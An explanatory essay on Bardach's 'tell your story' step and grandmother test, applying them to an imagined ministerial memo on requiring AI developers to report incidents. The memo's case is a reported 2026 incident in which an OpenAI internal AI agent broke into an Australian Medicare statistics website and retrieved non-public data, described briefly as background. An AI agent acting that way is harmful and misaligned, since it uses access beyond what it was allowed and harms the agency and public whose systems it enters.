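# Bardach's "tell your story" step and grandmother test, applied to AI policy writing

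## What is the "tell your story" step, and why does a method of analysis end with it?

Policy analysis compares possible courses of action on a public problem to help someone choose between them. One of the most widely taught methods is the Eightfold Path, which the American political scientist Eugene Bardach set out in a short handbook, *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*. Its eight steps usually start with defining the problem and end with "Tell Your Story", in which the analyst explains the finished analysis to the people who might use it. Bardach opens this last step with the Grandma Bessie Test, a quick check of whether the analyst can explain the problem and the answer to an intelligent outsider in one minute. He wrote for public problems of every sort, from burglary to carbon emissions. Nothing in the step is specific to artificial intelligence, so applying it to a memo on AI policy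 extends his advice.

A "story" here is the analysis put in an order that an audience can follow, and it need not have characters or a plot. The Mexican translation of an early version, Bardach's *Los ocho pasos para el análisis de Políticas Públicas* (1998), is more direct. It describes the end of the process as "la argumentación de una propuesta" (arguing for a proposal), where the later English text has "telling the story".

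### The workshop behind the book

Bardach (1940–2026) spent his academic career at the University of California, Berkeley, where he helped found the school of public policy now called the Goldman School. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eugene Bardach*, he wrote books on how politicians assemble coalitions for a bill, what happens to a law after it passes, how inspectors enforce safety and environmental rules, and how agencies work together. The handbook came out of his teaching. According to the World Government Summit's *Eugene Bardach*, students in the school's required workshops helped local officials and managers of public bodies and charities with real problems their organisations faced. One project dealt with how a city should adapt to climate change, another with how California might promote fish farming. He coached more than 600 such projects.

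That setting probably explains much about the last step. Students in Bardach's workshop wrote their analyses for a client, who had to understand the result well enough to act on it. In an ordinary seminar, they would have written for a professor who already knew the subject.

Bardach (2012) says in *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* that the book began as a handout. He wrote it because he and his colleagues gave students so much work that some skipped lectures and missed ideas he thought essential. With the handout, he felt he would have done his duty even if students still missed the ideas. The handout grew, and colleagues at other universities started using it. His intended reader remained "a beginning practitioner preparing to undertake a policy analysis", though he also used the text with undergraduates and executives. He assumed readers knew some basic economics and expected them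 to use proper textbooks alongside it. LSE's *Book Review A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis by Eugene Bardach* (2012) attributes the book's status as a classic partly to its brevity and readability.

Bardach also numbered the steps because he was writing for beginners. He considered policy analysis "more art than science", but he reasoned that beginners who must choose between too much structure and too little will sensibly choose too much.

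### The eight steps

1. Define the Problem: state what is wrong, often as too much or too little of something.
2. Assemble Some Evidence: gather facts about the problem and about what might be done.
3. Construct the Alternatives: draw up the courses of action to compare.
4. Select the Criteria: choose the standards for judging results, such as cost or fairness.
5. Project the Outcomes: estimate what each alternative would bring about, which Bardach thought the hardest step.
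6. Confront the Trade-offs: work out what each choice gives up on one goal to gain on another, compared with a base case, often what happens if nothing changes.
7. Decide!: pick an alternative, as if the choice were the analyst's own.
8. Tell Your Story: explain the result to the client and to anyone else who will use it or fight it.

Few real projects go through the eight steps in order. Bardach expected analysts to repeat steps, sometimes more than once, and to treat their early versions as tentative, because the problem definition, the list of alternatives and the criteria will all probably change as the work goes on. Analysts gather evidence throughout. Sometimes the client has already settled a step. A boss who says "find an extra million dollars for this program" has defined the problem and most of the criteria. Some tasks also have to be restated before the steps fit them. An analyst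 designing a system to protect a subway from attack, for example, starts from a performance objective instead of a problem.

The first and last steps of the method change position least. Defining the problem is usually the right place to start, and telling the story is "almost inevitably the ending point". The last version of the problem definition will probably also help to structure the story.

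Some scholars of public policy doubt even this much order. One group accepts the steps as parts of the work but denies that they come in sequence. Another holds that both the steps and the sequence are detached from how policy gets made. Bardach had conceded most of the first objection, and he admitted that the path can be mechanistic when taken alone. The second objection is harder to answer, but it seems to count more against the path as a description of government than as a checklist. Bardach offered it mainly as a checklist, to remind analysts of tasks they might otherwise forget.

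### Deciding before telling

Step eight depends heavily on step seven, and one of Bardach's own examples shows how. A police chief can spend $1 million a year on extra overtime for the night shift, which would prevent 200 burglaries, or $250,000 a year on replacing patrol cars faster, which would prevent 50. Going from the cheaper option to the dearer one costs an extra $750,000 and prevents an extra 150 burglaries. That is $5,000 for each extra burglary prevented. (The cars also come out at $5,000 per burglary, so on these two criteria neither option is the better bargain, and the chief's real question is how much prevention to buy.)

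By the end of step six the analyst has that figure. In step seven the analyst pretends to be the chief and chooses. Bardach treats this as a check on everything done so far. If the choice feels hard, the reason may be that the trade-offs are still unclear, that a crucial cost estimate is too fuzzy, or that nobody has thought enough about what could go wrong when the police department tries to carry out the plan. He argues that analysts who cannot convince themselves that a course of action is plausible probably won't convince a client, "and rightly so". Better slides would not fix this, because in his view the client's doubt would be justified.

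Bardach's second check is the twenty-dollar-bill test, named after an old joke. A man spots a twenty-dollar bill on the pavement, and his friend, an economist, says it can't be one, because somebody would have picked it up already. In the test, the analyst asks why an idea isn't already happening if it is so good. Bardach thinks the analyst has usually overlooked resistance from officials and others with a stake in the present arrangement, or the lack of anyone with a reason to push the idea through. If the idea fails the test, the analyst reworks it until some version passes.

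An analyst who has made a decision may still keep it private. Bardach allows a story that only clarifies the trade-offs and leaves the choice to the audience. In the police case, one analyst might recommend the overtime, while another might give the chief only the figure of $5,000 per extra burglary, since the chief is better placed to judge whether residents would want to pay it. The private decision is still useful in the second case, because trying to choose is about the best way to find out whether the trade-offs are clear enough for someone else to choose.

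An analyst with an undisclosed preference can present "only the trade-offs" and still choose and arrange them to favor one option. Bardach's ideal of transparent method and interpretation reduces this risk somewhat, since a client who can see how the analyst got each number can argue with it, but it doesn't remove the risk. With an open recommendation, the client at least knows which way the analyst leans.

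### Why telling counts as part of the analysis

A person deciding for themselves could stop at step seven. Bardach adds the "tell your story" step because he sees policy analysis as "a social and political activity". The results affect many other people, the analyst usually works with colleagues and for a client, and the audience includes opponents as well as supporters. A correct answer is of little use to these people if none of them can follow it.

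Technical quality alone doesn't explain which studies influence policy, though people trained in the sciences often think a sound study will have its effect because it is sound. Many good studies have had no visible influence, while some technically poor ones have drawn attention to a real problem and prompted a sensible response. Rigour is still necessary, but an analyst who wants a study to be used has to do more than make it sound.

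Bardach also has a reason that concerns disagreement. He thought analysis serves politics by showing that some arguments are better than others and deserve to win, and by marking out common ground. Two opponents who seem to disagree about values may discover that they mostly disagree about how much likelier Policy A is than Policy B to ease the problem, which is a narrower disagreement and easier to resolve. They can only discover this if the analyst has set out the reasoning in a form both of them can follow.

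The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone made the more ambitious case in *Evidence, Argument, and Persuasion in the Policy Process* (1989). He argued that the analyst screens evidence from several points of view, builds arguments about whether a policy is appropriate, fits those arguments to the intended audience, and presents them convincingly. He was opposing what he called a "decisionist" view, in which the analyst is a neutral technician who supplies information for a decision. In Majone's account, the analyst needs technical competence but also rhetorical and dialectical skill, the ability to persuade and to defend a case against objections. He thought this separated policy analysis from both academic social science and technical problem-solving disciplines such as operations research.

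Majone treats persuasion as part of the whole job, whereas Bardach makes it a numbered step at the end. One of Bardach's own examples suggests that Majone's picture is closer to practice. In 1996 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, compared four crime-reduction programmes with California's "three strikes" law, which imposed mandatory imprisonment on repeat offenders. RAND used the law itself as its base case, though it could have chosen a neutral starting point, and found three of the programmes clearly more cost-effective and the fourth possibly so. Bardach explains that the aim was to show that three strikes wasted taxpayers' money even on narrow crime-prevention grounds. The base case is chosen in step six, so RAND was already deciding what it wanted its audience to believe before the final step.

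Telling the story therefore affects the earlier steps, and Bardach allows for this by insisting that analysts repeat them. In the early handbook, he even recommended drafting a press release for studies that would never get one, because every analysis benefits when its author has to condense the message. The latest edition of Bardach and Patashnik's *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* goes further toward Majone's view. It lists "Forgetting That Analysis Doesn't Persuade—Analysts Do" among the common pitfalls of step eight.

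A skilled persuader can convince people of a bad analysis. Majone's conditions guard against this to a degree, since arguing through real objections tends to expose weak spots. Bardach guards against it mainly through the order of the steps, in which the analyst decides on the basis of the evidence before working out how to tell the story. This helps, but it relies on the analyst's honesty in step seven, and people are good at convincing themselves of things.

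### From the taxi driver to the grandmother

The test that opens step eight has had two names, and both are still used. Sasha Dobrovolsky, who took Bardach's class as an undergraduate in 1991, liked the handouts so much that he founded a small publishing house, Berkeley Academic Press, and made them its first book. Bardach told him he was mad, and the press did not last long. Brookings' *Eugene Bardach* gives the book's title as *The Eight-Step Path of Policy Analysis* and says it won Bardach the 1998 Donald T. Campbell award for creative contributions to the methodology of policy analysis.

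In the Mexican translation, published that same year, the person who asks about the analyst's work is a New York taxi driver stuck in traffic. A 2000 edition from Chatham House and Seven Bridges Press, under the new title *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis*, still had the driver. Grandma Bessie replaced him soon afterwards. The publisher's description of one printing, probably the second edition judging by its ISBN, mentions both her test and the twenty-dollar-bill test. The twenty-dollar-bill test was also a later addition, since step seven in the Mexican text doesn't include it.

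Replacing the driver with the grandmother changed little in the test. The set-up, the one-minute limit and the instruction to go back and start again after a failure all stayed the same. The main difference is that the listener now reacts more mildly to a failed explanation. The grandmother's eyes glaze over, whereas the driver would have called the analyst an egghead or something worse.

Bardach was the main author of the third edition, Bardach (2009), and the sole author of the fourth in 2012. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University who had trained at the Goldman School, then joined him. Patashnik (2025) lists three editions they wrote together: the fifth in 2015, the sixth in 2019 and the seventh in 2023. One library catalogue lists a copy as Bardach and Patashnik (2016), probably the fifth edition with a later date on its title page.

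In 2012, "Stop! Focus, Narrow, Deepen!" was advice at the end of step six to stop adding alternatives and work hard on the few promising ones. In the seventh edition, it is part of the name of step seven, "Stop, Focus, Narrow, Deepen, Decide!" Step eight, the last step, keeps its old name and still begins with the Grandma Bessie Test. The taxi driver still appears in popular summaries of the method and in the Spanish edition of the early handbook, which its Mexican publisher was still reprinting in December 2008.

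## What does the grandmother test check, and what does passing it show?

The Grandma Bessie Test takes up one paragraph in the fourth edition of Bardach's handbook, where he calls it "another little reality check". The analyst imagines a grandmother who is intelligent but "not very sophisticated politically" and has never heard of a policy analyst. She asks about the analyst's work and learns that her grandchild has been working on "the problem of" something. Then she says, "So, what's the answer?" The analyst has one minute to give a coherent, down-to-earth explanation.

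An analyst who starts to hesitate fails the test. Bardach says the analyst doesn't yet understand the conclusions deeply enough for them to make sense to anyone else, and should rethink them. An analyst who passes can start thinking about more sophisticated audiences, beginning with the client.

A minute of speech is roughly 150 words, so the analyst needs to know the answer and the one or two most important reasons for it. Bessie doesn't ask about the data, the method or the rejected alternatives.

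The choice of a grandmother is dated. Scientific American's *"Elderly Woman" Is Not a Synonym for "Clueless Person"* calls "explain it to your grandma" sexist and ageist, and the mathematician Rachel Levy (2013), in *Grandma Got STEM blog*, objected to the suggestion that grandmothers might struggle with technical ideas. Bardach's version is milder than most because his Grandma Bessie is intelligent and he adds a Grandpa Max. The test would work equally well with any bright outsider.

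### Two purposes, and the speech in the elevator

Bardach has two reasons for the test. First, it checks whether analysts understand their own analysis. Second, somebody may want to base a real decision on the analysis, and will then have to defend it in public. The analyst may never meet an audience like Bessie, but the police chief in Bardach's burglary example might well have to explain the overtime bill at a residents' meeting. The chief can only do that if the analyst's explanation was simple enough to repeat. Bardach calls this the task of "public, democratic education".

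An analyst can serve one purpose without the other. Someone who understands a problem perfectly but speaks only in jargon is no help to the chief. A fluent speaker can give the chief a one-minute explanation that is easy to repeat, even if the analysis behind it is weak.

In a footnote, Bardach says people sometimes call this challenge an "elevator speech". The analyst is stuck in an elevator with a boss, who asks how the project is going. The analyst has perhaps a minute to explain the work and why the boss should be interested "and perhaps persuaded". Bardach advises memorising the speech so that it is always ready.

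Bardach treats the two exercises as much the same, but the speech to the boss is partly a pitch, because the boss already knows what a policy analyst does and has the power to act. In MIT Communication Lab's *Policy elevator pitch*, the speaker gives a recommendation, a reason to act and the expected results, and succeeds if the listener answers "tell me more". Memorising the speech helps with the pitch but spoils it as a check on understanding, because people can recite things they don't understand. The grandmother test is probably most informative the first time, before the analyst has polished the answer.

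### Does trying to explain something expose the gaps?

Bardach offers no evidence that a stumbling explanation reveals poor understanding. The idea is old folk wisdom, and people often credit a version to Einstein, probably wrongly according to Scientific American. Psychologists have tested a similar idea.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more depth than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper, sets out their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated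 themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices, so an analyst who has spent months on a problem can have it too. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again across three studies with 607 people, and feelings of power had only a small effect on it, so seniority may not matter much either.

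In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure, previously used with zippers, to public policy, which is much closer to Bardach's case. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them work. Average self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. The drop was fairly small but appeared for all six policies.

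The same experiment's more famous result is that people took less extreme positions on the policies after explaining them. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against), the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after. In a third experiment, with 92 people, those with the strongest views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group if they had explained how the policy worked than if they had listed reasons for their position.

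The effect on people's positions has not replicated. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, also found no moderation. This is mostly good news for the grandmother test, because Bardach never promised that explaining would make anyone more moderate. His test needs only the effect that did replicate, which is that people who try to explain a policy tend to notice that they understand it less well than they thought.

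How much they learn from noticing is less clear. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of several. In three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants, those who tried to explain how a zipper works also lowered their ratings for things like helicopters and snow. In the second experiment, participants who only typed out a paragraph describing a room lowered their ratings too, by about half as much. So part of the drop seems to come from answering the same question twice, and some of the rest may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

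All of this suggests some ways to get more out of Bardach's test, though he doesn't propose them himself:

- **Say it out loud to a real person.** Bardach asks analysts to imagine the conversation. Meyers and colleagues suspect that when people merely reflect on how well they could explain something, much of the change in their ratings may come from rating themselves twice.
- **Put the notes away.** *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.
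- **Look at where the explanation stalls.** General unease could mean almost anything. An analyst who can't say why night overtime would prevent burglaries has a problem in step five, the projection of outcomes. One who can't say why overtime beats new cars has a problem in step six, the trade-offs.
- **Have Bessie ask "How would that work?"** Her actual question, "So, what's the answer?", is easier to get past.

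The last of these probably matters most. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Something similar can happen with a policy. "More police at night, because residents deserve to feel safe" is a coherent, down-to-earth answer, but it contains no mechanism. In Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment, with 112 people, listing reasons for a position lowered self-rated understanding much less than explaining the mechanism did. The small drop came from people who couldn't think of any reason. An analyst who answers Bessie with values could therefore feel comfortable throughout and learn nothing about the gaps in their understanding of the policy.

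### Can the subject be to blame for a failure?

Bardach's text attributes a failure to the analyst, which seems too strict. People also stumble because they are nervous or have never had to explain the idea without technical terms. Some answers also depend on an idea that the listener has to learn first. Cap-and-trade is a moderate example. The government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, and firms that cut their emissions cheaply can sell spare permits to firms that can't. That explanation takes about ten seconds. Explaining why the limit should be set at one number rather than another, when estimates of damage vary widely, could easily take more than the remaining fifty seconds.

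The objection is weaker than it first appears, because Bardach wants a coherent explanation but doesn't require a complete one. The MIT advice on pitches also lets the speaker leave out the detailed plan. An analyst with a very complicated subject can usually still say what should happen and the main reason why, and can add that the right level is uncertain. An analyst who can't say even that may not have an answer yet.

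A simple way to tell the cases apart is to give the analyst ten minutes. If the analyst then explains the matter well, the problem was keeping the explanation short, and the telling is what still needs work. If the analyst still flounders, Bardach's diagnosis is probably right.

### A clear explanation can be false

Passing the grandmother test is weaker evidence than failing it. In the burglary example, an analyst could tell Bessie that the city should replace its patrol cars faster because this prevents burglaries at a quarter of the price of the overtime. She would understand this at once, but it makes the cars sound like a bargain when both options cost the same per burglary prevented. An error in the estimates would be even harder to notice. If the overtime would really prevent 50 burglaries instead of 200, an analyst who believed the higher figure would give the same one-minute explanation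 just as confidently.

Bessie is badly placed to catch either mistake, and a clear explanation may make her less likely to look for one. Psychologists call this the easiness effect: lay readers tend to find scientific texts more credible, and to trust their own judgement of them more, when the texts are easy to understand. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared articles for the general public with articles for experts. After reading the easier articles, people agreed more with the claims and had less desire to consult someone more knowledgeable, though they still admitted some doubt, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. One proposed explanation is that people who can easily follow an account conclude that the subject is simple. Another is that easy text feels familiar, which makes it feel true.

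The effect also seems hard to remove. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) reports an experiment in which 179 people watched animated summaries of studies, in either plain or technical language. Viewers of the plain versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. Showing people a video beforehand to counter the bias made no difference. In earlier work the paper reviews, warning readers that a topic was complex or controversial, or that the source was not credible, sometimes weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Researchers have also found the effect with plausible but false claims, and among professional practitioners, so a client with relevant experience may be susceptible too.

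In one study, however, the effect appeared only when the text agreed with what readers already believed. Some experiments found instead that readers trusted a text more when it looked scientific. In a preregistered experiment with 1,467 lay readers, a more scientific style raised trust in research summaries, while easier wording had no effect. Plain summaries have also made readers more interested in seeing the full study, which is what an honest analyst would want. The evidence therefore supports treating a listener's satisfaction as poor evidence that an analysis is correct, but not the idea that plain language generally fools people.

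Bardach offers the test as a check on whether the analyst's conclusions make sense, and relies on the earlier steps to establish whether they are true. An analyst who stumbles over the explanation has a good reason to go back to those steps, but one who gets through it smoothly in a minute has shown only that an outsider can follow the account. If the account is wrong, the test's second purpose makes the error more harmful, because an explanation simple enough for the police chief to repeat will reach many people who can't check it.

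## What does the advice change in a memo about AI?

The rest of Bardach's step eight is practical advice for analysts who have passed the grandmother test. It covers who will read the analysis, what form it should take, what should come first and which habits spoil it. Suppose an adviser must write to the Australian minister for cybersecurity about whether the law should require AI developers to report serious incidents promptly. The adviser and the memo are invented for this report and don't come from Bardach, but the event behind the memo is real.

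### Where the twelve weeks went

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service website early on 19 June, Canberra time, and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the site.

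OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff got to the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

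OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and about four more to report it, and officials then took another nine days to pass the news up. Before recommending a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, the adviser needs to know that it would shorten only the four weeks between discovery and reporting.

The adviser also needs the right base case. Under the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, part of Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Here Services Australia held the data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information, so the scheme probably didn't require OpenAI to report anything. The minister needs to know that Australia has a breach-reporting law but that it may not cover a case like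 this.

The adviser is writing on 12 October 2026. Mandatory reporting is still only a possibility for laws starting in 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), so the base case is that AI companies choose when to tell the government.

### From jargon to one minute

The adviser's first attempt at an opening goes like this:

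> This paper canvasses a suite of regulatory modalities for optimising incident-notification architectures in respect of misaligned agentic behaviours across the frontier AI ecosystem, having regard to the evolving threat landscape.

Bardach calls this fault "inflating the style" and recommends George Orwell's essay *Politics and the English Language* to writers who commit it. He also dislikes a chatty, insider's style. The sentence mentions no event or decision, and "misaligned agentic behaviours" means only that AI systems did things nobody wanted. Harvard Kennedy School advises memo writers to assume the reader has no context, to avoid jargon and acronyms, and to be "painfully short".

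Trying the problem on Grandma Bessie produces something better:

> In June an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September. It says it found no sign that the system saw anyone's personal records, but next time it could be a hospital. Right now an AI company can often decide when to report a break-in. I think the law should make it report within three days of finding out. The first report can be short, and it would let the people who run the computers fix the hole and look for damage while the company is still investigating. We'd get some false alarms, and the government would have to pay people to deal with them. A deadline also doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the break-in, so we may have to make companies look harder.

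That takes about a minute to say. It also answers the follow-up question "How would that work?" by explaining what somebody could do with an early warning. An adviser who said only that AI companies should be accountable would have given Bessie a value without explaining how to put it into practice.

### The memo's first lines

A memo in Bardach's format starts with the date, the names and a short subject line. In the first sentence or two, the writer reminds the recipient that they asked for the memo and why. If nobody asked for it, the writer explains why it is arriving now.

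> 12 October 2026
>
> To: Minister for Cybersecurity and Home Affairs
>
> From: [Name], policy adviser
>
> Subject: Requiring AI developers to report serious incidents
>
> You asked whether the law should make AI developers report serious incidents promptly. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell us that one of its AI systems had broken into a Medicare statistics website. AI companies can often choose when to report such a break-in. Until they do, the organisation affected may not know to fix the security flaw or check for damage. I recommend a legal duty to report within three days of discovery. In the Medicare case, we would have heard almost four weeks sooner. The main uncertainty is how quickly companies notice these incidents. OpenAI took almost eight weeks. If that is typical, a deadline alone would achieve little, and I would also recommend requiring companies to monitor their AI systems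 during testing.

Bardach's two pieces of advice about openings seem to conflict. He wants the analysis to open with the problem, so that readers can see what motivates it. He also wants the conclusion first, and calls making readers wait for it "spinning a mystery yarn". The conflict hardly matters in a short memo, because the problem and the conclusion both fit in the first few lines. In a long report, an executive summary can state both.

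The memo has no section called "Background". Bardach is wary of such sections because policy analysis is about the future, and it often isn't obvious how the past affects it. He expects the writer to show the connection. A page on the history of Australian technology regulation probably wouldn't meet that standard. The timeline of the breach meets it because it shows which part of the delay a deadline could shorten. It belongs next to that argument, under a heading that states the point.

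### Comparing the alternatives

After the opening, Bardach's usual arrangement gives each alternative its own section, with its likely outcome and the evidence for that outcome, followed by a discussion of the trade-offs among the alternatives. The criteria often don't need their own section. He wants each table to make one main point, two at most, and suggests putting the main one in the title.

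**A three-day deadline would have brought the Medicare warning forward by 26 days, but faster detection could have saved more**

| Alternative | When the government would have heard | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 September, as happened | The company picks the date |
| Protected voluntary reporting | Late August (illustrative) | The company still picks the date |
| Three-day deadline after discovery | By 15 August | More false alarms and incomplete reports |
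| Deadline plus a duty to monitor tests | Late June (illustrative) | Costs companies more and takes longer to set up |

Under protected voluntary reporting, the government would promise to limit what its agencies can do with information that companies volunteer, so that companies have less reason to withhold it. Many in the industry would probably call this the best option. Bardach tells analysts to compare their recommendation with whatever they or others consider the next best course, so the memo has to take it seriously. It has an advantage for near misses, because under a compulsory scheme companies could easily define the term narrowly to avoid reporting them. But OpenAI said it waited to report because it wanted a complete account. If that was the reason, a promise of protection might not have made it report any sooner.

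The main trade-off is between earlier warning and the work that incomplete reports create. As an illustration, suppose the deadline would cost the government A$2 million a year more than the voluntary scheme, mostly for staff to chase details and rule out false alarms, and would give four weeks' extra warning of four serious incidents a year. Each extra early warning would then cost A$500,000. The minister only has to decide whether such a warning is worth at least that much, even though nobody can say exactly what it is worth. Bardach calls this break-even analysis. His example is a car safety standard that costs $2 million for each life it saves. Officials can decide whether to adopt it without agreeing on what a life is worth.

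A memo written in December would need a different base case. On 10 November, the government announced a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of incidents (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The planned standards would also make companies keep security controls in place throughout development and allow independent evaluation of their models (*Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, Xinhua, 2026). This plan is closer to the fourth alternative than to the third.

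None of this was law yet, though news reports could easily make it sound more settled. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the officials who reviewed the incident recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government accepted that recommendation and planned to introduce a bill in 2027. "No change" would now mean carrying on with that plan, and a useful memo would address how many days "rapidly" should mean and which incidents should count.

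### Who else will read it

Bardach's advice on audience starts with the client. He asks whether the analyst and client have a long-term, face-to-face relationship, because that determines how easily the analyst can correct a misunderstanding. A minister may well read the memo late at night with nobody there to ask, so it has to make sense without the adviser. The prime minister had already said publicly that OpenAI took "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (2026), so the adviser doesn't have to argue that the delay was bad and can use the space to explain what would shorten the next one.

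The next readers to consider are people who might use the memo for their own purposes, such as OpenAI, its critics and the parliamentary opposition. Bardach warns that scare words can put off some of these readers without the writer noticing. The government's media release, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" its websites. "Rogue" suggests a malicious machine, and "hacked Medicare" would make most Australians think of their medical records. Very mild wording also misleads. OpenAI's email called the matter a "security vulnerability", which could describe any hole in a website, even one that nobody had used. The writer could say "An AI system broke into a Medicare statistics website", which is accurate and alarming enough.

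Bardach also asks whether some parts of an analysis should go to only some readers. Details of how to break into a government website are an obvious example. The government published the 18 recommendations from its review but withheld the full report, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons.

An analyst who makes a clear recommendation should raise the likely objections and answer them. The memo has at least three to deal with:

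- **Early reports will be wrong.** Some will be. The first one need only say whose system was involved and what the company doesn't yet know, with a fuller account to follow.
- **Companies will stop looking.** This is harder to answer, because a clock that starts at discovery does give a company a reason not to discover anything. It is a good argument for adding the duty to monitor.
- **Penalties won't work on companies this rich.** The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in November that fines had failed and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The minister could add criminal penalties later, though they might also make companies more guarded in their first reports.

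The adviser then drafts the press release that Bardach recommends: "AI companies will have three days to tell the government when one of their systems causes a serious incident." Bardach also suggests imagining how an opponent would describe the proposal, and the adviser quickly thinks of an attack: "Minister gives AI companies three days. His own government took nine."

The criticism is fair, and the adviser should change the recommendation. A report within three days is of little use if it goes to an inbox that somebody checks once a day. The memo should also recommend a contact point staffed around the clock and a rule about whom the staff must tell. An adviser who had left publicity to the press office might never have noticed the gap.

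### What to leave out, and which doubts to keep

By this stage the adviser knows much that the minister doesn't need. For example, OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and the agent had first tried, and failed, to get data from another health agency. Neither detail affects the decision, so including them would be what Bardach calls "showing off all your work". Other material matters to somebody but would slow the minister down, such as how the agent got the server to run its instructions, the legal analysis of the privacy scheme, and the draft definition of a "serious incident". Bardach would put most of that in appendices, but keep enough in the text to show that the writer knows the subject.

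Another pitfall is following the Eightfold Path too closely. The eight steps are for working the problem out, and the minister doesn't need to read through "Select the Criteria" to reach an answer. Listing without explaining is a related mistake. The memo can list four serious alternatives at the start because there are so few. If it listed fifteen, including a ban on all AI testing, the minister would forget most of them by the next page, and the adviser would be including the weak ones only to reject them.

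The pitfall that needs most care in AI policy is compulsive qualifying. Here is a bad case:

> A reporting duty might get at least some incidents reported sooner, but there is considerable uncertainty and more evidence is needed.

Bardach would have the adviser write "A reporting duty would usually bring warnings forward" and keep the exceptions for the next section. If they can't wait, they can go in a footnote or a sentence in brackets.

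Bardach gives no rule for deciding which doubts can't wait. A reasonable one is to ask whether the client might choose differently if the doubt were resolved the other way. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June and others to 19 June, which looks like a difference in time zones and can go in a footnote. Whether the agent saw personal information matters more, and so far the assurance that it didn't comes from OpenAI's own review. But if it did, the case for a deadline would only get stronger, so the words "OpenAI says" are enough. The number of reports a year is very uncertain, and the memo can say so beside the cost estimate. The doubt about how quickly companies notice incidents has to stay in the opening, because if they are slow, the minister would choose the fourth alternative instead of the third.

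Words like "usually" and "most" can also mislead. "Most AI incidents do little harm" could well be true, and the prime minister called the direct effects of this one "minor", but the case for a reporting duty rests heavily on the rare incident that isn't minor. A writer can often leave the exceptions for later in a memo about burglaries without misleading anyone, but in a memo about AI the exception may be the whole reason for acting. It should then go in the same sentence as the generalisation: "Most incidents do little harm, but one in a hospital or a power grid could do a great deal."

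The seventh edition adds a pitfall, "Forgetting That Analysis Doesn't Persuade—Analysts Do", which seems to be a warning against relying on the document alone. Harvard Kennedy School similarly advises that a memo is sometimes the wrong tool, or only records a decision that people are reaching some other way. The adviser should probably ask for ten minutes with the minister, and first talk to the officials who would have to answer the phone at three in the morning.

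## Does plain storytelling work on policymakers when the subject is AI?

The best evidence, an experiment on American state legislators, supports a qualified yes. Emails that told a story about AI drew more clicks and webinar sign-ups than emails that only introduced the sender, and about as many as emails with expert information. It is much less clear whether plain stories help policymakers understand AI or make better decisions about it.

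### Six emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, and every email invited legislators to a webinar that December.

Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the US and China, or the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral facts about AI, with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff then measured link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance.

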